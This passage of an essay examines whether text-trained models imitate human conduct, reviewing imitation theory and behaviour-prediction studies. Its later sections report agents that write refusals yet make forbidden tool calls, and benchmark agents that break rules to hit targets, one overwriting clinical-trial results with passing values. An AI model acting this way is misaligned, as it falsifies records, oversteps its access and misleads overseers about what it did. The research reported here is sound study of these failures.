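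This is a real advantage, and it does not require *p*, but it has limits, some of which the post acknowledges. Nobody knows how much data the convergence takes, and forecasts might converge faster on whether a book is enjoyable than on whether it is dangerous. The post also warns that forecasts can fail once developers train a mimic to produce an effect in the world rather than a feature of its text. In one example, they reward the mimic for books that persuade a random reader of their main claim. Real persuasive books cover many subjects, but the mimic writes only books arguing that the sky is blue.

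Forecasts also need data about the kind of situation in question. A later paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), examines what happens without such data. It studies an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible rule for how people behave and gives each one a weight. Simple rules start with more weight, and rules that predict people's actions well gain more.

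Take a rule that fits everything people have done so far, and an event that has never happened. Now write a second rule that agrees with the first until the event occurs and then does something wild. Both rules fit all the data equally well, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. The second rule keeps a share of at least

2^(−Δ)

of the first rule's weight, where Δ is the number of extra binary digits needed to describe the event and the wild behaviour. If Δ is 20, the share is about one in a million. If it is ten, the share is about one in a thousand. The imitator has to allow for acts that the people it learned from would never have done, because it has not seen enough to rule them out.

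Training on more data helps only because it covers the simple events, so the events that are still new take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow and compare it with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. The training penalty also does little to remove such small probabilities. If people never do something and the network assigns it a probability of one in a million, the penalty on what they do instead rises by only about a millionth.

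A pure imitator would still take the wild action only very rarely. Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, which can make such rare actions more likely. Real neural networks are also not ideal Bayesian reasoners, so the proof applies to them only loosely. The paper proposes instead an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure what a human would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but nobody yet has a practical version to test.

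The case for the imitation bound also relies on a claim that no record can support. Cohen and Hutter claim that very few people with total control over humanity would accept its extinction, but nobody has been in that position. This is a reasonable judgement about human values, though a model would have to extrapolate from the conduct of people with much less power.

Agents will encounter less dramatic gaps in the written record much more often. For example, no office worker has had to decide what to do while reading 10,000 colleagues' mailboxes at once, so no text shows how a considerate person would behave in that position.

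### An imitator that cannot keep up

So far the imitator has been perfect, or at least ideal. Paul Christiano's main objection in Arbital's *Against mimicry* is about an imitator that cannot do everything the human does.

In one thought experiment, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

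The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so slow stacking never counts as a match. If the robot fails in a share *f* of its trials, the chance that a random robot trial matches a random human trial is 0.05 × *f*. A robot that fails as often as the person, in 5% of trials, will match in 0.25% of cases. One that fails every time will match in 5% of cases, the highest rate it can reach. Christiano notes that several other natural measures of good imitation favour the same result, including how hard it is to tell the robot from the person.

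The teacher wants the robot to stack slowly and successfully, but a strict rule of never doing anything the human wouldn't do forbids this. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that a real imitator will obey the rule, and that we should not want one. The robot's behavior will depend on how it approximates a goal it cannot reach. He thinks the sensible response is to have people score the robot's attempts and train it to score well, but this gives up the simple safety argument for imitation.

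Language models face a version of this problem whenever the writer had abilities or information that they lack. A scholar adding a footnote usually has the book at hand. A base model with no record of a suitable book will often produce a plausible author, title and year, because footnotes contain those things. The result looks like a scholar's footnote, but few scholars would invent a source. The honest continuation would be "I can't remember a source for this", but scholars hardly ever write that in a footnote, so training discourages it just as it discourages slow stacking.

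### Predicting people without resembling them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes after seeing only the product, a model has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to report what happened in the laboratory, while a model predicting that section has to work out the results beforehand.

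Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. Training teaches a model to predict which errors people will make, not to be as error-prone as they are. An actress who could predict your errors would likewise not be as error-prone as you. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the actress learning to predict every drunk in a particular bar. Getting drunk would not help her, because she would start to confuse one drunk with another.

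Some readers objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, not what sort of system the training produces. Another objection was that his comparison is unfair. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is beyond any human, but so is doing almost any human task perfectly. His critics mostly accepted the narrower claim that the task keeps rewarding ability after a model reaches human level.

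That narrower claim matters for the wallets because real training data contain more than personal accounts. They might include a police officer's complaint about how few wallets people hand in, an experiment in which researchers dropped wallets and counted the returns, and an angry post by someone whose wallet was never returned. These sources conflict with the personal accounts, and a strong predictor does better if it can explain all of them together. The two towns can be told apart once the data include police records. A model could therefore contain the true return rate of 60%, even though 96% of the personal accounts describe returning the wallet.

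However, training does not reward the model for using the 60% rate when it continues a personal account. Its average penalty for the word "returned" is 0.16 if it gives that word a probability of 96%, and 0.53 if it uses the true rate. The more accurately the model represents how much finders exaggerate, the more accurately it will reproduce the exaggeration. It would use the true rate in a different context, for example after "Researchers dropped 1,000 wallets and found that".

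The same separation can also be a problem. A model might reproduce our rules about reading other people's mail and also represent accurately how often people break them. Whether an agent with access to a mailbox follows the rules or behaves as people do depends on which texts its situation resembles, and on any later training. Even in models that have had such training, words and choices can differ. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found no significant link between how strongly models associated themes of altruism with positive words and how altruistically they chose. One model, Mistral Nemo, scored 0.96 out of 1 on the associations and 48% on the choices. Many models scored close to the maximum for associations, which makes a link harder to detect, and the choices were only answers in text.

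## Can a model trained on text predict what people actually do?

So far, language models have predicted people's answers to questions well, but they have been much less accurate at predicting choices that require people to give something up. Researchers have tested both, usually to find out whether models could replace volunteers in social science experiments. If writing recorded conduct accurately, a model trained on it would predict what people do about as well as it predicts what they say.

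### Forecasting answers

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. One group might read that most of their neighbours recycle while another reads nothing, and the difference between the groups' answers is the effect of the message. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) gathered 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. The researchers gave GPT-4 the messages and questions, had it answer in the role of many different imaginary Americans, and calculated the effects from its answers. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at .85 and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

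The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. The paper also tested 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower for these, but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

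Further training on people's answers improves a model's predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They report that their best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's responses in studies it had not been trained on.

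The outcomes in Hewitt's 70 experiments were survey answers, so the .85 correlation is evidence about what people say. The effect of a treatment is also easier to predict than the level of an outcome. Suppose GPT-4 simulates people who each promise $5 too much to charity. The error is the same in both groups and disappears when a researcher subtracts one average from the other, much as an error shared by everyone doesn't affect the correlation between people's reports and the truth. A model could therefore rank messages very well and still be wrong about how much people give.

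Field experiments come closer to conduct because they test treatments on people in ordinary life. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used such models to predict the results of 276 field experiments, and 78% of the predictions were right. Accuracy was lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. People also often misdescribe themselves on these subjects, as LaPiere's hotel owners did. But economists had already published these experiments, so the models' training data may have included some of the results.

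### Results the model has already read

Milgram's obedience experiment is an extreme case of this problem. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had language models play the participants in several classic studies, including Milgram's, and reproduced his main finding that most people obey. But nearly every introductory psychology textbook reports that 65% of his participants obeyed, so a model trained on those textbooks could produce obedient participants without any general ability to predict how people behave under orders.

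A fairer test would use a model trained only on text written before 1963. It would probably make the same mistake as the students and psychiatrists who predicted the outcome of Milgram's experiment, because the written record didn't show that most people obeyed until Milgram published his count.

Predicting conduct that nobody has yet measured and written up is a harder test. GPT-4 passed a version of this test for survey answers, because its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that were unpublished when its training data ended. To test predictions of actions in the same way, researchers need new records of what people did.

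### The same people, asked and paid

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, collected both answers and choices from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. Participants repeated the survey and games two weeks later, which shows how consistent each person's answers and choices were.

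The researchers then gave a language model information about each person and asked it to respond as that person would. They began in 2024 with GPT-4o, and the latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. In the table below, errors in the games are on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
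| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.21 |

With both the interview and survey answers, the model's accuracy was about two thirds of the way from what demographics alone allow to the person's own consistency. In the games, the added information gave no improvement over demographics. Predicting the average choice for everybody gives an error of 0.28, and the model did no better at predicting what a person did with money, even with two hours of that person's own words.

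People's choices in the games correlated at .90 with their own choices two weeks later, so there was something stable to predict. The simulations' choices correlated with people's at .56 when the model had only demographic facts, and slightly less, at .45 to .50, when it had interviews or survey answers.

Some of the survey items were also easy to predict. Park and colleagues removed duplicated questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one survey item in ten and a basis for inferring about four in ten. Surveys predict other surveys well partly because both ask for opinions. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what they value, but not how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is involved. This is the same say-do gap found in the earlier human studies, and here it limits a model's predictions.

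### Players who are too rational

The simulated players' average choices were consistently closer than people's to whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues measured eight ways in which simulated groups differ from real ones, such as having too little variety of opinion. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced seven of these differences by 46% to 64% but did not change the eighth, excess rationality.

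They also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and actual responses. It reached 75.2% on the survey and cut the error in the games to 0.24. However, it did so by predicting the same choices for nearly everyone, and its predicted contributions to others were now too high instead of too low.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues compared models' predictions with people's choices between gambles and found a similar bias. Offered either $40 for certain or a coin toss for $100, many people take the $40, although the coin toss is worth $50 on average. The models' predictions followed average payoffs more closely than people's choices did.

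When people explain somebody else's choice, they too tend to assume that the person was being rational. In the second half of that study, Liu and colleagues compared the conclusions that people and models drew from other people's decisions, and these matched closely. So the models agreed with people's expectations of one another while misjudging what people chose. One would expect this of a learner that had read many explanations of conduct but seen very little of it.

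### Training on recorded choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious remedy of training a language model on records of choices. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Each record gives, in ordinary English, the instructions, what the participant saw and which key the participant pressed. In one experiment, participants decide whether to plant trees of various shapes in one of two gardens and learn from the points they earn.

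These key presses are records of behaviour. They were written out as text, but nobody had to remember the act or decide whether it was worth mentioning.

The team built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by adding new parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number and training only those. Training used the penalty described at the start, −log *q*, but counted it only for the participants' responses, so learning to predict the instructions did not in itself reduce the penalty.

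Centaur's average penalty was 0.44 for participants who were not in its training data, compared with 0.58 for the unmodified Llama. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, while Llama assigned about 56%. The formulas that psychologists had built for particular experiments had an average penalty of 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

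Llama predicted almost as well as the specialist formulas without any training on the experiments. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge about people that Llama learned from text. But before each prediction, Llama also received everything the participant had done so far. Someone who has seen a participant press J eight times in a row can guess the ninth press without knowing anything about human nature, so we can't infer from the score how much Llama learned from text about what people do.

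Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. Psych-101 contains a game about spaceships hunting for treasure, and a later study used the same game with magic carpets. In the carpet version, Centaur's penalty was 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a specialist formula. On logic problems from a law school admission test, a kind of reasoning the team deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur's penalty was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. The improvement therefore extends beyond the experiments in Psych-101, although all of these tasks are experiments too.

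### One choice or a whole run of choices

Predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person for an hour. Suppose someone plays two slot machines. She picks the left one for 55 turns, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one for the remaining 45. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after her first. But if we use the rule to generate every choice after her first, it picks the left machine all 99 times.

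In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur in both ways. In a game like this one, where the better machine changes halfway through, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when it played alone. In some runs it never switched away from the machine that had stopped paying. The choices it was tested on predicting in this game came from a standard learning formula rather than from people, so the result is suggestive at best.

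The other two comparisons used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur's own play did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same task. In their simulations, Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with their 52.8. The two groups measured exploration differently, which may account for part of the disagreement. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, requires players to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people on this test.

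The distinction matters because the imitation bound assumes a small difference between imitator and human in every context the imitator meets, while a next-choice score measures that difference only in contexts that people's choices created. Once an agent acts alone, each of its actions becomes part of the next context, so a few unusual choices can lead it to a context no participant reached.

Another criticism is that Centaur predicts well even without the task instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it performed best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always output J. In both versions, Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialist formulas on all four tasks. When given only the sequence of key presses, it beat the formulas on two. Much of its skill evidently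 comes from patterns in the presses, such as how often people repeat or alternate.

A person told to press J would press J, so Centaur did not behave as a person would. But it had never been trained on people receiving that order, and it predicted significantly better with the real instructions than without them. An outside researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* thought four tasks were too few to refute the project but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

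Centaur can also exceed human limits. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalled too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that the approach leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". This objection is serious for a psychologist who wants to explain the mind, but matters less to someone who only wants to know what an imitator will do, provided its behaviour stays human in new situations. The digit recall and the card test put that condition in doubt.

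Researchers have nonetheless started using Centaur's output. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur supplied 25 artificial participants for each experiment, and agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories to explain the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories "can generalize to humans". If so, Centaur's simulated choices contain some real regularities. Each choice was a single pick between two options, which is much easier to imitate than a long task.

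### What post-training does to the resemblance

Most people use post-trained models, and post-training makes models slightly worse at predicting human choices. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions.

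The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every pair. The loss, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference divided by the typical spread of the scores), averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, so these losses are slight but very consistent. The losses are also growing. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the average rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.13 in the third and 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models kept improving.

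Post-training may make models more decisive, but that can't be the whole reason their predictions get worse. If 70% of people choose A, a base model might give A a probability of 70%, and an assistant might give it 99%. The assistant's penalty would be larger, but its best guess would still be A. Binz and colleagues found that the models' best guesses were also right less often after post-training.

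The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People reason with shortcuts and make predictable mistakes, while developers reward models for correct answers. A model that has learned to avoid these mistakes imitates people less accurately, even though it is a better assistant.

Further training can also make a model more like people, depending on what it is trained to do. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks it had not trained on, and it predicted people better than the model it was built from, with an average *d* of 0.28. *OdysSim* (2026), a project to build models that simulate human behaviour, scored models on several kinds of text by or about people, with lower scores being better. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored 12.00 overall and the instruction-following version 19.88. UserLM-8B, which Microsoft researchers trained to write like chatbot users,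 scored 8.38. Results on a second score were less clear, with the instruction-following version ahead at one model size and the base version at another.

The researchers also used Psych-201 to test personas, the common practice of telling a model whom to imitate. Before each participant's record, they added facts about the person, including age, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This changed prediction accuracy by a negligible amount, a *d* of between −0.02 and 0.02. It made no difference even in studies of children and adolescents, where age is known to affect behaviour.

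The model already had the participant's earlier choices, which may have given it the same information as the persona. Still, the result agrees with the one from Park's games. What people said about themselves helped a model predict their other answers, but it did not help predict their choices in either study.

### Simulated people who are too nice

Park's prompted players cared too much about money, but other simulated people have been too virtuous. According to *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making* (2024), a 2023 experiment found that language models made fair choices more often than people did in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Jacy Anthis notes that simulated respondents' answers are often biased, sycophantic or less varied than people's. *Social Simulations with Large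 Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that models in simulated chatrooms behaved like idealised people, and that their conversations were too positive and less varied than real ones.

This niceness has at least three possible sources, including the social desirability bias in the text, which a perfect imitator would copy. It could also come from post-training, in which developers reward politeness and discourage cruelty, whoever the model is supposed to be playing.

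The third source is the difference between the most common choice and the average. Suppose 55% of people in a dictator game give away half their money and the other 45% give nothing, so the average gift is 27.5%. A model that always outputs the most common choice gives 50% and looks almost twice as generous as the people it imitates, even if its data doesn't flatter people and it wasn't trained to be polite. Something like this may have happened with Park's fine-tuned model, which predicted the same choices for nearly everyone and was too generous.

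The December 2025 study *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* had models answer questions from a long-running American election survey as imaginary voters. Their answers clustered on the socially acceptable options. Rewording the questions in a neutral, third-person form moved the answers closer to those of real voters. People also tend to be franker when a question is less personal, so the models may have picked up this habit from text. But post-training could also have taught them to be careful with personal questions.

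A clean test would give the same moral choices to a base model and its post-trained version, then compare both with records of what people did. Psych-201 supplies the pairs of models and the records, but its published results measure how well models predict choices, not whether they predict kinder behavior than people show. There is good evidence that simulated people are nicer than real ones, but the cause is still uncertain. If the cause is mostly post-training, we can infer little from this niceness about the effect of imitating text alone.

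### Outside the laboratory

Psych-101 and Psych-201 contain real choices, but the participants have agreed to take part and know that researchers will see every key they press. A bad decision usually loses them a few points or pennies, and nobody loses a job or a friend over one. FeldmanHall's study showed how much people's behaviour can change when a hypothetical reward becomes real money, and there is no reason to think that it would stop changing at stakes higher than a university can afford.

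Being watched also affects what people do. These records show how people act under observation, with clear instructions and a small number of permitted responses. They include no examples of an office worker alone with a colleague's open mailbox. Centaur has narrowed the gap between text and conduct for choices made by pressing a key, but it is hard to know how much of that improvement would carry over to situations where no one is watching.

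Online shopping is a more natural setting, because customers spend their own money and shops log every click. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), Yuxuan Lu and colleagues used nearly 32,000 real shopping sessions and had language models predict each customer's next action from the session so far. Without fine-tuning, the models were right about 12% of the time. A much smaller model fine-tuned on the click records was right about 17% of the time.

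These percentages are less dismal than they look, because nobody could predict a stranger's every click and a shopping page offers far more options than a psychology experiment. But shoppers are about as well documented as anyone can be. People have written millions of reviews, wish lists and explanations of their purchases, and a model trained on a large share of them still failed to predict nearly nine in ten clicks. Reviews hardly ever mention the other products a shopper clicked on before choosing one.

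## What changes when the model acts through tools?

An agent on a shopping site can click for itself instead of predicting a customer's next click. Before giving it a credit card, its owner might ask what it would do in various situations. Its answers would be statements about its own conduct, and in people such statements are a weak guide to what they do. The agent's work is a long series of small decisions that nobody watches, and people seldom write about such decisions.

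### A report due at five o'clock

Suppose a sales team gives an agent access to the company's files and email, then asks it to send a client a report within two hours. The report needs figures from a finance folder. The staff handbook requires anyone outside finance to get the finance manager's approval before opening this folder, and the manager is on leave until Monday. Because of an old oversight, the agent's account can open the folder anyway.

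If the team had asked the agent beforehand whether it would open a restricted folder without approval, it would very probably have said no, which is the answer found in codes of conduct, training courses and advice columns. But during the task, the agent has to make this decision along with several others before five o'clock.

| What the agent has to decide | Guidance in what people write |
|---|---|
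| Whether to open the folder without approval | Plenty, nearly all of it against |
| Whether to use figures visible in a file preview that its search brought up | Almost none |
| Whether the manager's approval from last quarter still counts | Little, beyond advice to check |
| How long to wait for the deputy manager before trying something else | Almost none |
| Whether to use last quarter's figures instead | Plenty against inventing figures, little on how clearly to label old ones |
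| What to tell the sales team afterwards | Plenty in favour of honesty, little on which details to include |

An employee would make most of these decisions in seconds and forget them by evening. Her email to the client would read "Report attached" no matter how she got the figures.

A questionnaire usually covers only whether to open the folder. The agent could answer it perfectly and still rely on an old approval that the manager never meant to last. Once the agent has read the file preview, the figures are in its context, and it also has to decide whether to leave them out of the report.

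### Choices on paper

Researchers have used several methods to compare what models say with what they choose. Some of the choices are much closer to real action than others, and answers to multiple-choice questions are the furthest from it.

In *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,225 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks directly about an opinion, a value or a piece of economic theory, and the other applies the same principle to a situation. For example, a model might agree that all children should finish their education before they start work. It then plays a school careers counsellor and chooses whether to encourage a struggling student to stay or steer him towards an early job.

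The researchers tested 12 models and counted how often the two answers matched. Random answers would match half the time. GPT-4-Turbo scored highest, at 76%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat lowest, at 49%. If GPT-4-Turbo answered some pairs consistently and guessed on the rest, its score would mean it was consistent on only 52% of the pairs.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to reverse their answers to one kind of question, then checked whether their answers to the other kind changed. The effects were weak and unpredictable, so teaching a model to express a principle did not reliably teach it to choose accordingly.

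The "deed" in this test is the model's choice between A and B in a story that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. Some of the mismatches also have nothing to do with hypocrisy. In the economics pairs, a model had to define a concept and then use it in a calculation, and a model that gets the definition right but the calculation wrong is not being inconsistent.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) covers more situations with a test called ValueActionLens. The test combines 12 countries, 11 social topics such as health and religion, and 56 human values. Each combination has one written action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Six models first rated how strongly they agreed with a value, answering as someone from a given country, and then chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues found substantial mismatches between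 the ratings and the choices. For GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3-70B, the match was mostly worse for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini answered as a Nigerian and disagreed with "social power", meaning control over others. When asked which action was "more aligned with your value on" social power, it chose to decide which health care provider the whole family should visit. A model could reasonably take this as a request for the action that shows social power, in which case it chose correctly. Some of the measured gap may come from this wording.

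Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, used questionnaires to measure both the values and the choices of models. They asked models about privacy, helping others and whether they would accept data sharing, and found that how closely choices matched values varied widely from model to model.

All three studies compare one kind of stated conduct with another. This is like asking LaPiere's hotel owners about Chinese guests in general and then about a particular Chinese couple, without observing what the owners do when a Chinese couple arrives.

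### Bets and chosen tasks

In a slightly more realistic test, the model's choice has a consequence within the task. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. On average, every model rated human experts higher, by 5 to 31 points.

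For six of the tasks, the researchers then asked the models to bet $100 on either a human expert or an algorithm. Before betting, a model saw ten predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose the better one would have picked the human and the algorithm equally often. The models bet on the algorithm in about 70% of trials when predicting students' performance. For heart disease, where they favoured it least, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the human in 35%, with no preference in the rest.

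No model could really win or lose $100, so the money was hypothetical, as in the studies of charity pledges. The bet and the trust rating were also different questions, because only the bet came with a track record. A person might trust doctors in general and still bet on a particular program after seeing its results. But this difference can't explain why models so often bet on the algorithm when its record was worse. The main results date from mid-2024, and all eight models are now old.

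*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment, models picked the shorter or longer version of a task and then had to complete it. In another, they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices affect what the model does next, although nobody knows whether a longer task is a burden to a model as it is to a tired employee.

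### Refusals and tool calls

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives details such as a recipient and a message. The same model also writes ordinary sentences, so researchers can check whether its tool calls agree with them.

When a model acts through tools, its words and actions often don't match. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) found a recurring pattern across several leading models, in which agents wrote a proper refusal but still proposed an unsafe action through a tool. Blocking the action did not always stop the agents from proposing it. An auditor who read only the conversation would conclude that these agents had behaved well.

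Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted cases in which a model refused a request in writing but also made the forbidden tool call. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools for handling sensitive information in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and collected 17,420 usable runs. Most of the harmful requests used known tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Even when the instructions stressed caution, 219 of about 4,500 runs combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. The share of written refusals that came with such a call ranged from 1% to 31% across the models under these instructions, and from 7% to 79% when the instructions encouraged tool use.

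Some of these cases are less strange than they sound, because the agents made their calls before writing their final answer. An agent could open records, see what they contained and then decline to pass them on. A clerk who did this would have broken the rule about access but not the one about disclosure. The mock tools also had no passwords or other obstacles, so the test measures what agents attempt rather than what they would achieve in a real company.

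*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses a different design, comparing the same request with and without tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request appeared once as ordinary chat and twice with tools available, and fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. The table gives the results for five open models under normal wording, without added pressure.

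| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The values in the last two columns are similar. Unsafe calls were not much rarer for requests that a model had refused in chat, so a refusal was not a good sign of how the model would act. For Qwen3-14B, a refusal in chat made almost no difference. Model size didn't predict the results either, as the largest of the five models ranked in the middle.

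Command R's figure is low partly because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues recorded the tool calls without executing them. They also changed the wording of each request when they added tools, often naming the tool to use, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the tools themselves. The models are also small or fairly old compared with the agents that companies now use.

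Tools may weaken refusals even when the tools are harmless. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) tested models with tools for zooming in on images and tagging objects. When the models used the tools, the rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests rose by as much as 68.7% in relative terms. An increase of that size would raise a failure rate of 20% to about 34%.

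### A rule in the way of a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 invented situations in which nobody asks the agent to do anything harmful, but a rule gets in the way of its task, such as producing a report for a sales team. Each agent works inside an isolated computer with real files and commands, so it can actually change records. Its instructions give it a role, a set of rules and a target that it can't quite reach honestly.

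In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database lists 30 who qualify and 25 whose test results are slightly too high. One model treated the 25 results as possible data entry errors, although nothing suggested this, and overwrote them with passing values.

Li and colleagues tested 12 recent models. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for most models. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five product families and rose in four.

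Small changes in the setting had large effects. In two scenarios, the agent had to analyse experimental results and report whether they met a statistical threshold. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. A questionnaire about research ethics would probably not reveal that difference.

The researchers later showed the models their own runs and asked them to judge them. Each of the 11 models with violations recognised between 61% and 96% of its own as unethical, so ignorance of the rules can't explain most of the violations. However, judging a finished run is easier than noticing, halfway through a long task, that a correction to the data has become a falsification. Similarly, people who only heard about Milgram's experiment said they would stop, but most participants did not.

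The 40 scenarios are artificial, and nearly half of them concern healthcare and drug trials. Language models scored the runs without any human check, although in 96.5% of cases at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a run counted as a violation. The study is good evidence that capable agents will break a stated rule to reach a target, but it doesn't show how often they do so in actual offices.

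### How the question is put

The size of a measured gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked each model's stated priorities by asking it which of two values mattered more. They then ranked the values again by the model's choices in 3,000 written dilemmas where values conflict, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

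When models had to pick a side in both the abstract value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlations rose markedly, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama-3.1-405B. But when models could also give these answers to the dilemmas, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below.

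Both changes have the same explanation. When a model has no real preference between two values but is forced to choose one, its answer is mostly noise. Removing weak preferences from the stated ranking leaves the strong ones, which predict choices better. In the dilemmas, though, some models answered "depends" nearly every time, which left very few decisions to build a ranking from.

A researcher could therefore make the same model look fairly consistent or very inconsistent by changing the list of permitted answers. This is a serious problem for tests like Xu's, which offer only A and B. Mahajan and colleagues tried a simple remedy, putting each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas, but the model's choices often matched the ranking less well than without it.

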